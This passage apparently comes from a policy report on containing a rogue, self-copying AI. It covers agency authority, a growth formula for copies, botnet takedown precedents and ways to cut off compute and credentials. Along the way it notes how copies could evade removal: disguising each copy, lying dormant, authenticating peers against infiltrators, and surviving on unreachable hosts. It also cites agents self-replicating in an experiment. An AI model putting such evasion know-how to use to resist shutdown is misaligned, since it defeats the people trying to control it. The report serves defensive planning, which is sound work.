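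The group coordinates the agencies, but each keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. The FBI might want to leave a captured copy running to see which hosts it contacts, while CISA wants to tell the owner to wipe the machine. Neither can overrule the other, so a serious disagreement would have to go up to the White House. That delay may be acceptable in an ordinary breach, but in Air and colleagues' experiment a model spread to three new hosts in under three hours. The agencies would do better to agree beforehand on how long anyone may watch a copy before removing it.

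Authority over US government networks is also divided. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* reports that, under a memorandum of June 2026, the director of the NSA can issue emergency directives for national security systems, which include many military and intelligence networks. CISA issues such directives to civilian agencies. If copies of the AI reached both kinds of network, the NSA and CISA would each be giving instructions.

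In December 2024, CISA published a draft revision of the national response plan, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024). As SecurityWeek explains, the draft separates detection, when agencies decide whether an incident is significant, from response, when they contain it, eradicate it and recover. CISA also said it would write additional plans for more specific problems. A fragmented rogue AI would be a good subject for one, because it would keep spreading while agencies were still deciding whether the incident was significant.

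In October 2026 the government added another body. WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. Officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office help lead it. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter in mid-October.

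The force mostly coordinates policy and writes recommendations. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its reported tasks, which include studying risks to energy, finance, transport and water, and considering whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to report security breaches. None of these tasks involves directing the FBI or CISA during an incident. The force has 120 days to report to the president, until around February 2027. Clayton, who already headed the office responsible for intelligence support, now has more influence over AI policy. People may expect him to be in command in a crisis, but the reported charter does not give him that role.

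His office could also be a victim. *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026) describes a November breach of a network that the CIA and ODNI use to gather publicly available information. No classified material leaked. Under PPD-41, an agency that suffers a breach must look after its own operations and also take part in the wider response. Each lead agency therefore needs a named substitute and a way to communicate that does not depend on its usual network.

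Several other key posts were unsettled that month. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leaving, and that senators had questioned the nominee to run CISA about proposed budget and staff cuts. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* describes his successor as acting director. Congress could clarify who is in charge, but Sanger and Volz noted in September that no single committee is well placed to lead, because AI affects jobs, the military and much else.

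### Britain and China

Britain relies more on general emergency arrangements. One ministry normally leads on each kind of emergency, and when a crisis involves several ministries, ministers and officials meet in a committee known as COBR. For a cyberattack, the National Cyber Security Centre helps victims and the National Crime Agency investigates serious offences. UK AISI knows the most about how AI agents behave, but it is a research body and cannot give orders to companies or host owners.

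The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations. As with an American declaration, they can do so without identifying a culprit. The Act defines an emergency largely by its effects, including disruption to communications, energy or the supply of money. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse within 30 days, and much sooner if Parliament does not approve them.

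These powers would be suited to dealing with a rogue AI that had already disrupted banks or power stations. Early on, when copies are fewest and easiest to remove, ministers would have to argue that the software threatens to do a great deal of damage even though it has done little so far. Governments have been reluctant to use the Act even in severe crises, and did not use its emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

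China has added AI to its existing national emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's emergency law divides emergency work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI, in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

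Setting severity levels in advance should save time because officials won't have to invent a scale during the crisis. But the guidelines are for companies that provide AI services, and a rogue copy on a hijacked computer has no provider to follow them. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They propose making developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes, but once copies have spread, a government needs emergency measures.

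### What the published plans leave open

A response plan is of little use in the first hours unless it specifies who decides, how fast, and on what evidence. PPD-41 partly specifies who decides by naming lead agencies. It directs agencies to notify one another "rapidly" but sets no deadline, and its threshold of likely "demonstrable harm" leaves a lot to judgement.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers write and rehearse procedures for raising the alarm. This is sound advice about what a plan should contain, but the main recommendations are addressed to broad groups such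 as "government stakeholders", so an official reading them during an incident would not learn whether the decision was theirs.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal, was more specific about institutions. It called for a dedicated US emergency unit, a hotline with trained staff, clearer responsibilities for each agency, regular drills, and triggers that would activate a plan. The Super Intelligence Force has taken up incident reporting, but its reported tasks do not include setting triggers or running drills. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise said the United States had not done the planning needed to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down.

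Filling the gap would not take a long document. The following is only an illustration, but it shows how specific a plan could be:

| Decision | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a suspected host for 24 hours | Duty officer at the lead agency | Within an hour | Two independent signs of a self-copying AI |
| Search the host, or keep it isolated for longer | A judge | Within 24 hours | Records showing what the software has done |
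| Shut down infrastructure that many people share | President or prime minister | Within hours | Confirmed spread that smaller measures have failed to stop |
| Retaliate against a state | President or prime minister | No deadline | Strong evidence of that state's involvement, after investigators have tested other explanations |

Requiring two signs before isolating a host keeps false alarms manageable. In the earlier example with a second check, about 100 innocent customers would be cut off for a day, which is tolerable if the government compensates them, but cutting off 100,000 would not be. Most governments would need new legislation for the first row, because officials generally lack the power to order a private company to disconnect a customer on this kind of evidence.

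## How fast copies must be removed

The deadlines in a response plan depend on how fast the copies multiply. Responders have to remove copies faster than the remaining copies make new ones, and a short formula gives the required speed.

### The formula

Let N(0) be the number of copies when the response starts and N(t) the expected number t days later. Each copy makes new copies at rate b, the average number per copy per day. Copies also disappear at rate d, because responders remove them, owners wipe their machines or hardware fails. A rate of d = 0.3 a day means that a copy lasts a little over three days on average. At any moment the population gains bN copies a day and loses dN, and adding up these changes over time gives

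N(t) = N(0) · exp((b − d)t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The population shrinks only if d is greater than b.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) derive the same formula from the agents' attempts to spread. Each attempt lasts a time τ and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of all agents disappears during the time an attempt takes. Then b is κq/τ and d is μ/τ, so the population grows whenever q is greater than μ/κ. A low success rate may be little protection if failed attempts have no consequences for the copy. A copy that tries once an hour and succeeds 1% of the time, adding one copy each time, still has a b of 0.24 a day.

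### An illustrative example

Suppose there are 10,000 copies, with b = 0.1 a day and d = 0.3 a day. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured either rate for AI copies outside a laboratory. The population halves every three and a half days, leaving an average of about one copy after 46 days. The chance that no copies remain on day 46 is only about even. It reaches 99% around day 67.

*Estimating the distribution of time to extinction of infectious diseases* finds that the average time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the starting number, but in inverse proportion to the gap between d and b. In this example, starting with 100,000 copies would add about 12 days, whereas halving the gap would roughly double the time, to about three months.

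Now suppose 5% of the copies are on hosts that responders cannot find, cannot legally touch, or cannot get the owner or government to clean. On these out-of-reach hosts, d is zero.

| Day | Copies within reach | Copies out of reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 860 | 1,660 | 2,520 |
| 30 | 24 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 46 | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The total number of copies falls by three-quarters in the first twelve days, which makes the response look successful, but it is back to its starting level by day 30. Doubling the removal rate on the hosts responders can reach would clear those hosts in about 18 days, but there would still be 50,000 copies on day 46. The share of hosts that responders cannot reach therefore matters more than how fast they clear the rest.

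Responders also need continuing access to these hosts, because shrinking that share once is not enough. If they removed 250 of the 500 copies on the first day and then lost access again, the remaining 250 would grow back to 500 in a week. With continuing access, removal can be quite slow. At a removal rate of 0.12 a day on these hosts, the 500 copies would fall to about 200 by day 46.

The table assumes that out-of-reach copies spread only to other out-of-reach hosts, as they might inside a country that refuses to help. If every copy instead spreads at random and 5% of new copies land out of reach, the outcome is much milder, with about 1,450 copies remaining on day 46. The number still grows by 0.7% a day, and it would grow by 0.5% a day even if copies within reach were removed instantly.

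### Whether a few survivors die out unaided

When b is greater than d, a small group of copies can still die out by luck. Let x be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The copy disappears before it reproduces with probability d/(b + d). Otherwise, with probability b/(b + d), it makes a new copy first, and both lines then have to die out. So x = d/(b + d) + x² · b/(b + d), whose solution below one is x = d/b. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits this result to Kendall, who derived it for a disease that starts with a single case.

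If n survivors spread independently, the chance that all their lines die out is (d/b)^n, which is zero if d is zero. Suppose responders have stopped looking, copies spread at b = 0.1 a day, and breakdowns and reinstalled software still remove them at d = 0.05 a day. The line of a single survivor then dies out half the time, but the lines of ten survivors all die out only about once in a thousand times. Removing the last few copies is therefore worth a lot of effort.

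Surviving copies may also spread less successfully when there are fewer of them. Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that b can rise with the number of agents if they share what they learn about breaking into machines. A population below a critical size then shrinks and one above it grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but need to succeed in 20% to keep their numbers steady, and the population grows only if it starts above about 463.

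If this is right, responders could push the population below the critical size and let it decline, or cut the copies' communications so they stop helping one another. But the figure of 463 is too uncertain to plan around. Doubling the assumed benefit of collaboration lowers it to about 86, and Crawley and Tanaka check their theory against OpenAI data on cybersecurity tasks that go up to only 16 agents. They call their model a toy and don't claim that any existing population is near such a threshold.

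### Testing the formula on computer worms

Researchers have closely measured several worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer without human help. Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest of its time. It began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software, six months after Microsoft released a patch. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

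Starting from one host, the formula predicts 75,000 infections after about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. It fits the early spread well but overshoots later, because it assumes an unlimited supply of hosts. Slammer increasingly hit machines it had already infected, and its own traffic clogged the networks it spread through. Epidemiologists correct for the shortage of hosts by multiplying b by the share of suitable hosts that are still uninfected, which turns the exponential curve into an S-shape. In the example above, 500 copies could never become 50,000 if only 20,000 out-of-reach hosts could run the model.

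The formula is more accurate for Code Red, a slower worm from July 2001. The number of infected computers doubled about every 37 minutes, so the formula gives a little over 11 hours to reach 359,000. The worm actually took about 14 hours.

Nobody removed the Slammer worm in time to affect its spread. Many sites began filtering out its traffic within an hour, which is quick for a human response, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The filters reduced network congestion but prevented very few infections.

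The formula also keeps d constant, but a human team can clean only so many hosts a day. Removing 10,000 copies at 0.3 a day means cleaning about 3,000 hosts a day at the start. If b is 0.1 and the team can clean only 1,000 hosts a day, it can eliminate the population only if it starts when there are fewer than 10,000 copies, because a larger population makes new copies faster than the team can remove them. At that value of b, an unopposed population doubles in about a week, so a week's delay could let it grow beyond the team's capacity.

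### Removing many copies at once

Responders can escape this limit if one measure works on all identical copies. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable machines. They first assumed a perfect defence, in which every machine is notified of a new infection at the same moment. Blocking infected machines one at a time held the worm to 1% of machines only if each block took effect within 20 minutes of infection. Defenders had two hours if they instead blocked all traffic containing the worm's recognisable code, because they could use the code from the first infection to block every later one.

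This advantage disappears if each copy looks different. Defenders would need a new signature for every infected host and would again face a 20-minute deadline. An AI could probably vary its copies more easily than a worm could. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiment used several methods to transfer the weights and set up their copies in different ways, without any instruction to evade detection. Copies can also adapt to whatever responders do, so a d measured in the first week may be too optimistic for the second.

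The simulation showed the same problem as the 5% example when the defence had gaps. Filters at the 100 best-connected internet networks covered 99.7% of the routes between the networks with vulnerable machines. Against a worm that probed 100 addresses a second, ten times Code Red's rate, the defenders still could not be confident of keeping infections below 18% of hosts. Reacting in under a second made no difference, because the worm spread through the few unfiltered routes.

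Some owners also act much faster than others. Most took 16 days to fix the flaw that Code Red used, and thousands still had not fixed it after six weeks. Attentive owners act first, so the average d falls as a clean-up proceeds, and a worm can persist for years on neglected machines, as Conficker did.

Hidden copies are even harder to account for. Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out that a better-designed worm could have stopped spreading after ten minutes and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines. Investigators would then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the hosts. While a copy is dormant, its b is zero, but its d is also close to zero. Responders who count copies by their network traffic would see their count fall sharply even though N had hardly changed.

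### What early computer viruses add

Most malicious software that can copy itself never spreads across the internet as Slammer did. At IBM, White, Kephart and Chess tracked infections on several hundred thousand office PCs for six years (*Computer Viruses*, 1995). Fewer than 10% of the thousands of viruses then known for the DOS operating system ever turned up in a real incident on those machines.

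Their explanation uses the same two rates, which they call the birth rate and the death rate. A virus whose death rate is higher than its birth rate may infect a few machines before dying out. Even a virus with a higher birth rate could spread slowly in the 1990s, because people mostly exchanged floppy disks with a small circle of others. An infected machine soon ran out of new contacts, so growth could be closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve. Copies of an AI would face a similar limit if they could reach only the machines on one company's network, but not if they searched the whole internet.

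The IBM data also show the effect of a one-off clean-up. In early 1992 news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March, and huge numbers of people checked their computers. They found far more viruses of other kinds than Michelangelo. Reported incidents fell for a few months, then rose again. The scare had lowered N but had not permanently changed b or d. An intense two-week campaign against AI copies that then stopped would probably have the same result.

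Lowering b can work as well as raising d. One of the first DOS viruses, Brain, spread when people started their PCs from infected floppy disks. White and colleagues attribute its decline to the arrival of hard disks, after which people rarely started PCs from floppies. The equivalent for a rogue AI would be a shortage of chips it could use.

### Why an AI should spread more slowly than a worm

Slammer was 376 bytes and fitted into a single network packet. The larger Qwen model's weights are about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times as large. A 100-megabit connection could send over 30,000 copies of Slammer every second but would need more than two and a half hours to send the weights once. Slammer could also run on any machine with the vulnerable software, while the model needs a suitable GPU, which few machines have.

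Even so, Air and colleagues report that one replication takes only 30 to 60 minutes. If each copy always had another suitable machine available, the population could double about as fast as Code Red did. The shortage of suitable machines is therefore a bigger obstacle than the transfer itself. A copy that gained access to one new GPU server every ten days would have the b of 0.1 used in the example, which seems possible for an agent that can steal login details or rent machines.

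An agent that calls a company's model through stolen accounts may spread much faster than one that has to copy its weights to each new computer, until the company cuts it off.

Slower spread gives people more time to respond, which helps only if they use it. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 10 days for the median time organisations take to detect an intrusion. If owners removed each copy as soon as they detected it, and detection were equally likely on any day, d would be about 0.07 a day. With b at 0.1, the number of copies would still grow by about 3% a day.

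## Taking copies off computers: the methods used against botnets

Leaving removal to the owners would therefore fail, so somebody else would have to clean their computers. Police, courts and companies have done this to botnets since about 2009, in operations called takedowns. A well-prepared takedown can cut hundreds of thousands of computers off from a botnet's operators within days, but several botnets have come back within months.

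### How a takedown works

Investigators first map the network. They take apart a sample of the malware to see which servers it contacts, then ask hosting companies and foreign police who rents those servers. This can take years. According to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026), Europol, the EU's police agency, had been helping to find the infrastructure of the Sality botnet since 2017. The takedown came on 31 August 2026.

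Counting infected machines is difficult too, because home computers' internet addresses keep changing. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that a worm that spreads through USB drives appeared at 2.5 million addresses in six months, but at only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day.

Prosecutors then go to court for permission to search computers and seize servers and domains. Each country needs its own orders, so Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, helps synchronise them, while Europol coordinates the police. Companies can also go to court. In June 2026 Microsoft used a US racketeering law against two malware services that shared infrastructure and obtained court orders to seize their domains, according to ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’*.

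On the chosen day, police seize the servers that control the botnet, or hosting companies switch them off. Registries, which manage domain endings such as .com, hand over the botnet's domain names. Everyone has to act at nearly the same time, or the operators can move to servers that are still running.

The infected machines keep contacting the same domain names, but police or a partner company now receive the traffic. This method, known as sinkholing, cuts the operators off and produces a list of machines that need cleaning.

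Sality needed a different method because it had no central server. Its machines passed orders directly to one another, and each kept a list of others that it checked every 40 minutes. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the security company joined the network, which accepted any machine that replied correctly. CrowdStrike then removed the real machines from the lists and added its own servers. It could not contact computers behind firewalls directly, so it waited for them to connect and then emptied their lists.

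The operator lost contact with more than 15,000 machines, but the malware is still on them. It spreads by attaching itself to program files, so it can probably keep infecting new machines without orders.

Removing malware is easiest if it contains a command to delete itself, as the USB worm PlugX did. Hackers sponsored by China had used PlugX for years. By July 2024, French police had taken control of a server that could send it instructions. The command made PlugX delete the files it had created, stop running and erase itself, according to Courthouse News.

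The FBI first tested the command to make sure it did not affect anything else on the computer or collect the owner's data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, or roughly 30 a day. A team facing the 10,000 copies in the earlier example would have to clean about 3,000 a day at first. The FBI could have cleaned more than 30 a day, since it had less reason to hurry and had spent months identifying the machines beforehand.

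Owners usually hear about the infection from their internet provider, since only the provider knows which customer was using an IP address. For Sality, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation passes data from the sinkhole to providers and national response teams, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

Police try to arrest a botnet's operators on the same day they disrupt it. Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States disrupted four botnets with more than three million infected devices while Canada and Germany acted against the people who ran them. But operators often live in a country that will not hand them over.

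### Which botnets came back

| Botnet | What responders did | Scale | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conficker** | Companies and registries blocked its domains from 2009 | Millions of computers | The operators lost control, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later |
| **GameOver Zeus** | Police and companies in more than ten countries took over its network in 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | A redesigned version appeared within about six weeks |
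| **Emotet** | Eight countries seized its servers in January 2021, and German police had it delete itself in April | More than 1 million computers | It returned in November 2021 |
| **Qakbot** | The FBI took over its servers and uninstalled it in August 2023 | More than 700,000 computers | A new version appeared in December 2023 |
| **Volt Typhoon's routers** | The FBI deleted the malware in December 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | The hackers tried to rebuild it |
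| **PlugX** | French police and the FBI sent a self-delete command in 2024 and early 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks, and more abroad | Many machines remained infected in countries that did not take part |

Conficker was the first big test of cooperation between companies. Every day, each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them, so the operators needed to register only one to reach them. Microsoft, security researchers and the organisations that run the domain name system formed a working group to block the names in advance. The operators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 domain endings. The group persuaded almost all the registries that manage those endings to help, and the operators never regained full control.

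The working group was much less successful at cleaning infected computers, which its own review named as its main failure. In 2015, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten of Delft University of Technology found that national centres set up to help owners clean their computers had made no visible difference to how fast Conficker disappeared. This is discouraging because Conficker was an easy case. Its operators had abandoned it, and a patch was available before it started spreading.

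Emotet and Qakbot came back because the people behind them still had the software and the skills to start again. Emotet's operators also had help from Trickbot, an allied botnet that US Cyber Command had attacked in 2020. Trickbot was already on many computers and installed Emotet again. The alleged leader of GameOver Zeus, Evgeniy Bogachev, is still wanted by the FBI.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, used infected routers, most of them so old that their makers no longer fixed security flaws. The FBI removed the malware and blocked its communications, but restarting a router undid the block and left the router open to the same attack. The only permanent fix was to replace the router.

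China is also likely to keep replacing the botnets it loses because they are so useful, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026).

### Operation Endgame

European and North American police have responded to these failures by running takedowns as a continuing campaign. Operation Endgame, which began in 2024, targets the malware that gives other criminals their first access to a computer.

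In the first phase of Operation Endgame, in May 2024, police took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domains and arrested four people, according to Fortune (2024). A year later they targeted successors that had appeared since then, and Qakbot was among the targets. ZDNet.de's *Endgame 2.0* reports that investigators identified 37 suspects, most of them Russian, and obtained international arrest warrants for 20. In November 2025 police disrupted more than 1,025 servers and arrested one person.

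Police action against StealC, a program that steals passwords, shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. In June 2026 police disabled 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to StealC and two other malware services. StealC's operators changed their infrastructure and started again (Presse Augsburg, *Operation Endgame*, 2026). But Dutch police had kept watching for new servers, and much of the rebuilt network ran at a hosting company that German and Dutch police shut down in late October. By the end of the next phase of the police operation, on 11 November, police had taken down another 102 StealC servers.

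Five months is quick for an international police operation, probably because monitoring had continued, but it is still a long time for criminals to be operating again. The authorities also count 17 types of malware as neutralised since 2024. That figure is hard to interpret because StealC needed a second takedown and DanaBot, a target in May 2025, had resurfaced by November.

### Reaching computers in other countries

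Police need permission from each country where they want to clean computers. Researchers at Sekoia.io, the French security company that found PlugX's self-delete command, worried about the legal consequences of sending the command around the world. So they spent a week building a website where each country's authorities could see the infected addresses in their country and choose which ones to clean.

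Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the data and 22 showed interest in remote cleaning, but only ten carried it out. Sekoia's servers sent the command 59,475 times to 5,539 addresses, a small fraction of the 90,000 to 100,000 seen on a typical day. According to SC Media, more than 80% of the infections were in about 15 countries, led by Nigeria, India, China, Iran and Indonesia.

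PlugX was unusually easy to remove. The removal command was free, tested and already built into the malware, and the website eliminated most of the practical work. If most countries still did not use it, the earlier example's figure of 5% of hosts being out of reach looks very optimistic for copies spread around the world. Governments might act faster against a rogue AI because it would frighten them more than an old worm did, but they might also trust a foreign removal tool less.

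### Warrants that cover many computers

An American judge could once approve searches only in his or her own district, with few exceptions. The United States has 94 federal districts, and a botnet can have machines in all of them. In December 2016 an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allowed one judge to approve remote searches elsewhere in two situations:

- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is.
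- Police are investigating a hacking offence that has damaged computers in five or more districts.

For PlugX, the FBI obtained all nine warrants from the federal court in eastern Pennsylvania. It probably needed nine because such warrants normally last no more than two weeks. The rule gives no authority over computers abroad.

It allows police to search for data and to seize or copy it. It does not mention deleting software, but judges have accepted deletion as part of a seizure.

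Police must make reasonable efforts to tell owners, but can now do so afterwards. In 2011 the FBI asked owners for written consent before uninstalling a botnet called Coreflood, which it removed from about 19,000 computers. In the PlugX case, the Justice Department delayed public disclosure from August until January, according to The Record.

Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the amendment in 2016, partly because it would let one judge approve the hacking of a huge number of computers, most of them belonging to victims. Google had argued that such a warrant might not describe the places to be searched as precisely as the US constitution requires. The Justice Department replied that the amendment changed only which judge it could ask for a warrant, and that the constitutional requirements still applied. Without the amendment, investigators could have to submit up to 94 nearly identical applications.

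Government code could also break something on a machine that nobody at the FBI has ever seen. For PlugX, the Justice Department reduced this risk by testing an uninstall command that the malware's developers had written. A rogue AI is unlikely to come with such a command, so police would probably have to send new code to thousands of different computers, some of them in hospitals or factories.

In the comments under Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025), one anonymous reader accepted cleaning computers without their owners' consent only in an emergency with no other reasonable solution, and pointed out that PlugX had been active for years. Another said that having internet providers disconnect infected customers would take every device in the house offline and leave the infected computer free to connect somewhere else.

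Few owners would object to losing malware they did not know they had, and asking them first can warn the operators. But PlugX had no active operator to warn, so the case for secrecy was weak. It would be much stronger for copies of an AI that can read their host's email, because they could see a request for permission sent to the owner.

Deletion is also risky with an openly published model such as Qwen, because it could destroy someone's legally downloaded copy of the same weights. A better removal tool would stop the program, lock its files and give the owner a few weeks to appeal. Antivirus software already quarantines suspicious files in much the same way. Locking the files would also preserve evidence that police might need.

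The American rule also has two gaps. A copy that pays for its server has not damaged anyone's computer, so the second situation does not apply to it. Both situations also require a crime, so any law written for copies that nobody released would also have to cover remote removal across districts.

### Where the comparison with botnets fails

Police arrest botnet operators mainly to stop them from rebuilding. If no person controls a rogue AI, police have nobody to arrest, but they also don't face a gang that can start again from a country where it is safe from arrest. Any surviving copy could rebuild the network itself, and would need only another suitable machine, whereas StealC's operators needed new servers and a friendly hosting company. If a person did release the copies, an arrest would still help, because that person's computer might contain the original instructions and a list of the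 first hosts.

Most botnets also need a command channel. Once police control it, the infected machines receive no new tasks, which is why sinkholing works so well. An AI copy with its own weights would keep working without a command channel. The closest parallel is Sality, which can infect new files without orders, an ability that CrowdStrike's operation did not remove.

Copies that cooperate might still exchange messages, and responders could try to join in as CrowdStrike did. This could reveal where many of the copies are, even if it didn't stop any of them. However, copies of an AI could start checking one another's identity as soon as they suspected an intruder. Sality let unknown computers join its network because its developers wrote the protocol more than 20 years ago and could not easily change it. A new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

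Some botnet operators already resist takedowns. Chinese hackers tried and failed to stop the FBI from taking over a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*. Gootloader, a target of Endgame's November 2026 phase, long escaped police because its developers kept reworking it, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk*.

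These examples are mildly encouraging, since police beat adaptive opponents in both cases. But all the infected machines depended on a small group of people to adapt. With a rogue AI, thousands of copies might try different defences at once. Responders would learn most about a removal tool by trying it on a few hosts first, but the copies could learn from the trial too. It would be safer to test the tool on captured copies in a sealed laboratory, then use it everywhere on the same day.

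### What would still work against each kind of copy

| Step | Large model in a data centre | Small model on an ordinary computer | Agent that uses a company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mapping** | Cloud companies can search their records | Difficult, as no company sees all the hosts | The model's developer can search its logs |
| **Legal permission** | Orders to a small number of companies | Warrants covering many owners and countries | Often unnecessary, because the developer can close accounts under its own terms |
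| **Seizing servers and domains** | Stops the copy, because the server is its host | Little effect on copies with their own weights | Removes relays and control servers |
| **Redirecting traffic** | May slow spreading | May slow spreading and reveal some hosts | Stops the agent if it cannot reach another model |
| **Removal** | The company shuts the server down and deletes the weights | Needs a new tool | The developer cuts off access |
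| **Notifying owners** | Few owners to contact | Essential but slow | Needed to remove leftover programs |

Agents that use a company's model most resemble an ordinary botnet, because they depend on a channel that the model's developer controls. The developer can cut them off, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, but it would also have to search for agents using stolen accounts, which look like ordinary customers. Any downloadable model that an agent has installed counts as a separate copy.

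Police already have most of what they need to deal with a large model in a data centre. The server's owner can preserve its memory, switch the server off and then delete the weights. A hosting company that refuses could face the same action as the one used by StealC. Police mostly lack preparation, such as court orders drafted in advance that need only the server's details, and a contact at each cloud company who can act at night.

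Copies of small models on private computers are by far the hardest to remove. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing copies through their internet addresses, but warns that finding them all may be effectively impossible. Three things would improve the chances of success.

The first is a removal tool that works without the copy's cooperation. Companies that make operating systems and antivirus programs could distribute it, since their products already run on a large share of the world's computers. Most owners have also agreed to let antivirus software remove dangerous programs, which would avoid many of the problems with warrants and consent. Police could supply samples of captured copies, and an AI developer could help test the tool. Coverage would be worst on Linux servers, which often run without consumer antivirus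 software and contain many of the suitable GPUs.

Responders would also need a shared list of suspected hosts. Shadowserver already distributes similar lists for botnets, so extending its system would make sense. Each entry should state what kind of copy responders expect to find, because an internet provider that sees only a botnet warning might tell the customer to change a password and close the case. If a website like Sekoia's were built in advance, each country could use it to approve removals on its own territory within hours.

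Finally, somebody has to keep removing copies after the first big operation. Suppose a tool removed 90% of them in one day, and the rest grew by 3% a day, as in the last example. The population would recover in about 11 weeks. Endgame's main phases have come between five and twelve months apart, which would be much too slow. Monthly rounds would shrink the population if each worked as well as the first, but the survivors would increasingly be copies that the tool could not recognise or reach, so each round would need new samples and an updated tool. Programs that spread by themselves to clean infected machines could reach more machines, but they carry serious risks.

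## Cutting off computing power, money and human help

Copies that responders fail to remove may still depend on others for computing power, money and human help. Responders can pressure these suppliers without knowing where every copy is. This works best against copies that pay for their computing power, since copies on hijacked computers don't have to pay to keep running.

### Switching off the computing power

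An agent that uses a company's model sends a secret string called an API key with every request. The company can disable the key in seconds, but the agent may have others, some stolen from customers. The company therefore has to search its logs for features that the agent's requests share, such as instructions or tools. Cloud platforms also resell many models, so the developer must tell them what to look for. When Anthropic found in September 2025 that Chinese state hackers were using Claude against about 30 organisations, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

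Agents also hold passwords and tokens for other services, such as email and cloud storage, so participants in the May workshop warned that isolating one host may not stop an agent. ExecutiveGov reports that they wanted more work on revoking credentials. The October practices tell developers to revoke any credentials an agent has accessed, according to National Law Review, but the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar objects that their list of things to monitor omits tokens and service accounts. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for Amazon's cloud customers, advises organisations to list these credentials beforehand and decide which systems they can isolate without halting their business. The list of credentials has to include temporary ones, which can keep working for hours after someone disables the key that created them.

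A cloud company usually starts from an internet address reported by someone else. It looks up which account was using the address at the time, then searches for other accounts with the same payment card, phone number or stored files. It should copy the server's disk and memory before closing an account, because closing it can destroy evidence. If the customer is a reseller, the cloud company may see only the reseller's name and need the reseller's help to find the right server.

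In a data centre, the operator can shut the network ports that connect a cluster to the outside, which contains the copy while investigators study it. Before cutting the power, the operator has to cancel the job, because the software that runs large clusters automatically restarts failed jobs on other machines. The operator can then cut the power remotely through a small management computer built into each server, which works even if an intruder controls the main system. The weights stay on disk when the power goes off, so the operator also has to lock or delete them. A landlord who only rents out the space cannot log in to a tenant's servers but controls the cables and the power.

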